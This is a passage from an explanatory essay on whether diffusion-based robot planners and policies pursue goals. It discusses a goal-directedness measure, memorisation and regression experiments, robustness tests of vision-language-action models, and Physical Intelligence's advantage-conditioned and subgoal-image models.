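Retraining is less effective when chance is involved. Suppose the gamble's chance of winning falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and engineers retrain the planner on new recordings. If they still condition it on a return of 100, it still gambles every time. With the weight $e^{0.1R}$, it gambles 35 per cent of the time instead of 85, which is far too weak a response to the odds. This weighted planner gambles more often than not whenever the chance of winning is above about 2 per cent, whereas an agent maximizing average return would gamble only when the chance was above 60 per cent. The planner conditioned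 on 100 would switch if the prize of 100 moved to the other action, but in this example it doesn't respond to how likely the win is.

### How well a goal predicts what the planner does

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose does not require the system to adapt to anything. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, its full definition is:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{m \in M_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln m(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

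Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The set $M_U$ contains a model policy for every level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best. Each policy is the most random one that achieves its level, so the prediction requires no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success.

Suppose a system has two actions, one of which serves the goal, and it takes that one 90 per cent of the time. The best model gives that action a probability of 0.9, so its average log probability is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.33$. Guessing at random gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Longer tasks allow higher scores, so scores from a long maze and a short maze aren't directly comparable.

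For the maze planner, one would apply the measure to the whole loop's moves. The score should be well above zero, since the dot's route depends on the target. The unguided robot hand that carries a ball to a visible target should also score well, although its planner has no critic. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidate goals for the one that predicts best, so the goal doesn't have to be written down beforehand.

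MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. During offline training, the denoiser's noise predictions affect nothing in the outside world, so it scores zero for any goal there. Once engineers connect the same network to motors, its outputs do have effects, and it becomes part of a system that can score highly.

The score also depends on which goal one tests. For the planner that always gambles, "win 100" predicts its choice perfectly and scores the maximum of 0.69. The goal "earn a high average return" also scores 0.69, just as the cheese did for the mouse that always ran away from it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives behaviour worse than random a negative score, and in that version the second goal scores −0.69. This version seems better for judging a planner, because it distinguishes one that earns a high return from one that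 only generates plans showing it.

In Yang and colleagues' test with two slot machines, when the uncorrected model is asked for a win, it picks each machine half the time, so it scores zero for the goal of winning. Their corrected model picks the better machine nearly every time and scores close to 0.69. Both models learned from the same recordings, but only the corrected model's choices suggest a preference for winning.

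A frozen planner in a familiar maze scores high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but on Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent with respect to the maze's layout. An experimenter could bring the two results closer together by adding a wall and measuring the score again. The score should fall while the denoiser is frozen, because the dot would keep heading for the blocked corridor, and it should recover after retraining.

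## Whether diffusion policies on robots pursue goals or repeat demonstrations

Adding a wall is a good test for a planner, which predicts where the robot will go. But most diffusion models that control real robots are policies, which don't predict future states and usually learn from demonstrations without any reward. This makes them weaker candidates for goal pursuit than Diffuser. A robot that folds a shirt might be doing whatever gets the shirt folded, or it might be repeating the motions a person used to fold one.

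### Recovering from a disturbance

Much of this work builds on the policy Chi and colleagues published in 2023, which generates short runs of actions from camera images. Executing eight actions per run worked best on most of the tasks they tried. Their real block-pushing robot received ten commands a second, so eight actions would last 0.8 seconds.

Diffusion Policy adapts Diffuser's network but removes the step that fixes the end of a plan at a goal, because that step didn't suit a prediction window that keeps moving forward in time. The policy therefore has no built-in goal, although a user could still supply one as an extra input.

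Generating a sequence of actions together helps the robot keep to one way of doing a task when several would work. If it chose each action separately, it might start round the left of a block, switch to the right, and jitter between the two. Generating sequences also helps the robot avoid getting stuck at pauses. People often hold still for a moment while demonstrating, and a policy that predicts only the next action can learn to stay still once it has stopped.

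The policy did well on real robots with fairly few demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block onto a mark, then withdraw | 136 | 95% |
| Turn a mug upside down, with its handle to the left | 250 | 90% |
| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 90 | 79% |
| Spread the sauce | 90 | 100% |
| Unroll a mat with two arms | 162 | 75% |
| Fold a shirt with two arms | 284 | 75% |
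| Work an egg beater with two arms | 210 | 55% |

The best earlier method that Chi and colleagues tried on the first four tasks succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at pushing the block and in none of the attempts at the other three tasks.

They also interfered with the block-pushing robot. When someone shifted the block during the final adjustments, the robot went round and pushed it from the opposite side. When someone shifted it after the robot had finished and was moving away, the robot turned back and put the block in place again, although no demonstration showed it turning back. The mug robot also picked up mugs it had dropped, which nobody had demonstrated.

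This looks like goal pursuit in the behavioural sense, since anyone who assumes the robot wants the block on the mark can predict that it will turn back. But a much simpler mechanism can also produce recovery, as an example from Chi and colleagues shows. Suppose the state $s_t$ is an object's distance from a target, and the demonstrator always moves it by $-Ks_t$, where $K$ is a fixed number. A perfectly trained denoiser learns the same rule. With $K = \tfrac{1}{2}$, an object 8 cm from the target moves 4 cm, then 2, then 1. If someone knocks it back to 8 cm, the sequence starts again. The network corrects every disturbance by applying the rule it learned for moving the object from each position, without comparing outcomes.

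Predicting a run of actions takes slightly more knowledge. If the next state is $As_t + Ba_t$ plus some noise, the best prediction of the action $j$ steps ahead is

$$a_{t+j} = -K(A-BK)^{j}\,s_t$$

The factor $(A-BK)^j$ describes where the earlier actions will have left the object. Chi and colleagues conclude that a policy that perfectly copies state-dependent behaviour has to learn an implicit model of the relevant dynamics. So a policy can encode information about the consequences of its actions without ever outputting a future state.

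The failures look less purposeful. When the robot missed its first grasp of the mat, it tended to get stuck repeating the same motion. When it folded the shirt, it sometimes failed to stop making adjustments at the end. The successes are also ambiguous. In the simulated version of the block task, the mark never moves, so the policy may have learned either to cover the mark or to push the block to a certain place on the table. The agent that had only seen red doors raised the same problem.

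### Whether the policy looks up its motions

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, propose that diffusion policies memorise their demonstrations. On their account, the policy finds the training image most like the current one and reproduces the actions that followed it. They were puzzled that a network with over 100 million parameters could learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and that it worked best when trained far past the point of overfitting.

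Researchers trained a policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 different places, all outside a square in the middle of the workspace. Then they put the cup between the recorded places, moved it slowly across the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions. In the most extreme test, they replaced that camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

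To measure copying, they compared each motion $\tau$ with the closest recorded motion $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$, where $d$ is the average distance between matching points:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and a motion halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The policy almost exactly reproduced a single recording in every test, even when shown the cat and dog pictures. If it had learned how grasping varies with the cup's position, a cup between two recorded places should have produced a motion between two recorded motions.

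Chengyang He and colleagues then built a policy that is an actual lookup table. A network turns the camera images and the arm's position into a short list of numbers. The program finds the moment in the stored demonstrations with the most similar list and plays back the actions that followed it. If nothing stored is similar enough, it flags the situation as unfamiliar. On a real robot with the cup in familiar places, the learned table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time, while a simpler table that compared raw data succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The learned table took 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy.

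This is strong evidence of memorisation in this policy, but the experiment made memorisation likely. The network trained on only 30 demonstrations, one per cup position, so it had little data to learn anything else from. He et al. say that all their tests used small datasets, and that policies trained on much more data may start to generalise. Clark and Shkurti found that diffusion planners did start to generalise when they enlarged the training set.

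Their result also weakens the recovery tests as evidence that the policy pursues a goal. A lookup table that matched the current camera image to the most similar recorded one before every run of actions would also recover from many disturbances. After someone moves the block, the closest recorded image would show a block in roughly the same position, and the actions recorded with it would push the block towards the mark. The robot could therefore turn back even if no recording showed a robot turning back.

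A robot that uses a lookup table can still be goal-directed in the behavioural sense. We can predict its motions well by assuming it wants the cup, as long as the recordings cover the cup's position. But the table has no process that picks a motion because it leads to the cup. The demonstrator chose the motions for that reason, and the table stores them.

### Replacing denoising with ordinary prediction

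If diffusion policies mostly reproduce one motion per situation, their ability to represent several possible motions may not matter much. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this on 28 standard benchmarks by comparing flow-matching policies with ordinary regression, which predicts a single action in one pass. They used the same networks for both methods. They argue that earlier comparisons had usually given the generative method a better network.

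Flow matching beat regression by more than 5 per cent on only a few tasks, mainly ones that needed high precision. The two methods differed little on the block-pushing task, which researchers often use to show why a policy must represent several routes.

Pan and colleagues also sampled many motions from the flow policy at a point where the robot could go round the block on either side, and all of them went to the same side. Chi and colleagues, by contrast, found that their policy used both routes. The two groups trained different generative models, which may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues think demonstrations are usually so sparse that a policy rarely sees two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation, so it learns one action for each situation.

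They then averaged 64 sampled actions at each decision and executed the average. If the samples had included both routes round the block, the arm would have hit it. The success rate fell only from 97 to 95 per cent in block pushing, from 99 to 97 in the simulated kitchen, and from 80 to 76 in Tool-Hang, a simulated insertion task that needs very precise positioning.

To find out what does help on precise tasks, they built policies with only some of the components of flow matching. The table gives average success rates on Tool-Hang for one network design.

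| Policy | Noise added in training | Output refined in steps | Learns a distribution of actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | no | no | no | 46% |
| Noise only | yes | no | no | 54% |
| Refinement only | no | yes | no | 33% |
| Two-step policy | yes | yes | no | 74% |
| Flow matching, nine steps | yes | yes | yes | 66% |

The two-step policy first guesses an action, then feeds 0.9 times the guess back into the same network to get a better one. Its loss is

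$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(o, 0, 0) - a\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(o,\, 0.9a + 0.1z,\, 0.9) - a\rVert^2\right]$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $z$ random noise. The last input tells the network which step it is on. Training teaches the second step to repair a slightly noisy action, so an imperfect first guess does less harm. There is no randomness when the policy runs, and it never learns how the demonstrators' actions vary.

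One of their experiments suggests that the learned distribution matters more than they imply. When they replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, flow matching's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Some of that lead may therefore have come from handling the variety in the human demonstrations. Still, the two-step policy matches flow matching on those demonstrations, which is hard to explain if representing their variety is essential.

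Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to how policies act in unfamiliar situations. After a small disturbance, flow matching and the two-step policy produced actions closer to the kinds of action experts take in similar situations, although all the methods had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues don't know why repeated refinement has this effect.

So the sampling claim matters less for these policies than for planners. If a policy without random sampling does the same job, "it only samples" doesn't explain what the robot does. Diffusion policies may not sample faithfully anyway. Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Your Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that diffusion models given a condition, such as a robot's observation, consistently depart from the ideal denoising process, however large the network or dataset. As a result, standard samplers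 that should agree give different results. They suggest that the network smooths over differences between conditions.

### Robots that follow instructions

The policies described so far each learn one task. Many newer systems are *vision-language-action models*, which also take a written instruction. They start from a network already trained on images and text and add a smaller network, the *action expert*, that generates a sequence of actions by diffusion or flow matching. The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds its π series this way, and NVIDIA's humanoid robot model, GR00T N1, also generates actions by flow matching. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which introduces a robustness benchmark, lists both diffusion and flow-matching action generators among current designs.

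A user can change the model's goal by changing the instruction, much as they can by changing the last column of Diffuser's plan. The robot should then behave differently when the instruction or the object changes.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested whether robot policies still work when conditions differ from those in training. They modified LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background, and ran each of three models 50 times per task. Two of the models, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, came from Physical Intelligence and use flow matching. The third, OpenVLA, outputs actions as a series of symbols, as a language model outputs words.

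Models that scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks scored nearly zero when the objects were moved or the task changed slightly. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ always failed when an object was more than about 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 38 per cent of the time and the other two never did.

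Videos of the failures reveal more than the scores. When a model was told to put the salad dressing in a basket, it grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. When the dressing was removed and not replaced, the model closed its gripper on empty air. It made nearly the same motion when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

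The response to random letters is the weakest evidence against goal pursuit. If a scene in the training data nearly always goes with the same task, the scene alone is enough to predict what to do, and a person who received a garbled order in a familiar kitchen might also do the usual thing. Grasping the air is stronger evidence. A policy that sought the salad dressing would move the same way in training as one that went to the place where the dressing stands, but only the second would still grasp there after the bottle was gone. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the robot's policy would probably score high for reaching the place and low for getting the bottle.

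Denoising doesn't seem to be the cause, because OpenVLA has no denoiser and failed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also report large drops for all the main methods of generating actions. Pan and colleagues' results fit this. When they retrained $\pi_0$ on the original LIBERO tasks, its success rate on the hardest group was 82 per cent with flow matching, 78 with regression, and 82 with their two-step policy.

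These models' failures show that a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence that a robot understands an instruction. Because the models had specialised in a narrow set of simulated scenes, we can't conclude that every instruction-following robot repeats a memorised motion.

### Learning from its own attempts

Copying demonstrations gives a robot no direct reason to prefer an action that works to one that doesn't. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, added that preference to one of Physical Intelligence's models. Their method resembles Decision Diffuser's, because the model still learns by predicting recorded actions but receives a label for how good each action was. It works as follows:

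1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A critic trains on all the recordings so far to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds.
3. Each recorded action gets a label of good or bad, depending on whether the robot then did better than the critic had expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, including the failures, with the label as an extra input. On the robot, the input is always "good".

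The quantity behind the label is the *advantage*. If $V(o)$ is the critic's estimate for observation $o$, one recording gives the estimate

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the critic predicts success in 100 steps. If, ten steps later, the critic predicts success in 80 more steps, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction and the advantage is $+10$. If it predicts 95 more, the robot is five steps behind and the advantage is $-5$.

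The policy can also exaggerate the difference that the label makes:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o) \propto \pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid \text{good}, o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is simply the policy with the good label. Larger values work like strong guidance in Decision Diffuser.

A policy conditioned on such a label can be less likely to copy lucky gambles than one conditioned on a high return. In the earlier example, a safe action always returned 60 and a gamble returned 100 one time in ten. The average recorded return was 35, so every safe action beats the average, but only winning gambles do. A policy conditioned on the good label therefore takes the safe action 91 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 2$, whereas a planner conditioned on a return of 100 always gambles. This advantage depends on the threshold. If an action had to beat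 the average by 50 points to earn the good label, only winning gambles would qualify, and the policy would gamble every time.

Amin and colleagues report that their method more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Their robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. The company ran these tests itself, and the human corrections contributed to the result, but long runs on real machines are better evidence of competence than high scores in familiar simulated scenes.

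The change in the training data is more relevant than the espresso to whether the robot pursues goals. People and a critic now label the robot's actions by their results, and training uses those labels, so the robot's own successes and failures affect what it does next. The robot and its training together therefore qualify as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

The claim about the objective still holds here, as it did for Decision Diffuser, because the loss favours neither label. But the critic assigns the labels, and the deployed robot is always given the good one. The argument that imitation is safe also applies to less of this system, because some of its training data come from the robot's own attempts.

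### Pictures of what should happen next

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence presented *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a model that accepts more detailed requests. The researchers wanted to train it on failures and clumsy attempts without making the robot clumsy, so they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any stretches that contained mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. They say that without such labels the model would average good and bad ways of doing a task.

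The model has about five billion parameters, including 860 million in its flow-matching action expert. It receives the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". It can also receive *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look when the step is complete. A separate image generator produces them from the current camera views and the written step.

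In training, the image generator learns to produce the final frame of a recorded step. At run time, the system therefore generates a picture of a desired outcome and then actions to match it. This is the closest any of these robots comes to goal-directedness in the mechanistic sense, although one network generates the picture of the outcome and another chooses the actions. The procedure does not require the action expert to compare different ways of reaching the outcome. It may have learned only which motions usually come before such a picture.

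An experimenter could test how much the picture matters by replacing only the picture and keeping the instruction the same. If the hand moved to whatever position the new picture showed, including positions absent from the recordings, the outcome in the picture would be guiding the motion. If the hand kept reaching for the usual place, the picture would be doing little more than triggering a routine learned from the recordings.

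Some other robot models generate images or video as part of learning to act, and researchers have built policies on networks first trained to generate video. A model that generates future video together with actions, and then acts on the result, is a diffusion planner in the sense used here, with camera frames in place of the maze positions. Such models are making the boundary between planners and policies less clear, as is $\pi_{0.7}$, which generates a single future scene and leaves the motion needed to reach it to the action expert.

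Ai and colleagues report that $\pi_{0.7}$ followed varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry folding in its training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. When a person talked it through the steps, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. The researchers could then use the recorded coaching to train a high-level policy to give those instructions in place of the person.

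These results are evidence against pure repetition, because no recording contains the whole task. They fit recombination well, and Ai and colleagues describe them as new combinations of learned skills. Ai and colleagues also concede that earlier models of this type often struggled to follow even the instructions they had trained on, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. Running the missing-bottle test on $\pi_{0.7}$ would be informative, because a robot that searched for the bottle, or stopped, would be responding to the instruction in a way that the earlier models did not.

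### How far ahead the goals reach

The block-pushing policy is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, at least while the block stays in positions like those in the demonstrations. Its goal lasts for one task, which took the robot about 23 seconds on average, and each run of actions covers only a small part of that time. The robot keeps working toward the same result because the camera still shows a block out of place, so it doesn't need to store an intention between runs.

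The models in Zhou and colleagues' tests are goal-directed in the scenes they trained on, but the goal that best predicts their behaviour may be a place or a routine rather than the object in the instruction. The evidence of goal pursuit is stronger for $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which trained on the results of its own attempts, and for $\pi_{0.7}$, which can take on new combinations of steps. Even so, making espresso for 13 hours involves many short goals in succession. To show a 13-hour goal, a robot would have to do something early on because it would help much later, such as refilling the beans before a busy period it had reason to expect.

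Longer tasks depend on whatever supplies the next step. In $\pi_{0.7}$, this may be a person or the high-level policy, which receives a history of the steps so far. A goal such as a clean kitchen can then last through many runs of the action expert, though the action expert may need only the instruction to open the fridge.

Generating future states does not by itself give a robot longer-term goals. The planner that Huang and colleagues put on a four-legged robot generates 11 steps at 50 steps a second, so each plan covers about a fifth of a second. That is shorter than the sequence of actions that Chi and colleagues' block-pushing policy executes before its next observation. The four-legged robot's planner is more flexible, however, because it accepts new rewards, while the block-pushing policy has no input for a new target.

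Denoising therefore has little to do with whether these robots pursue goals. It can make precise movements more reliable, which helps a robot complete its task. But regression produces much the same behaviour on most of the benchmarks, a lookup table can grasp a cup, and a model with no denoiser also reaches for a bottle that isn't there. The demonstrations, instructions and labels have far more influence on what the robot pursues and how well it handles changes.
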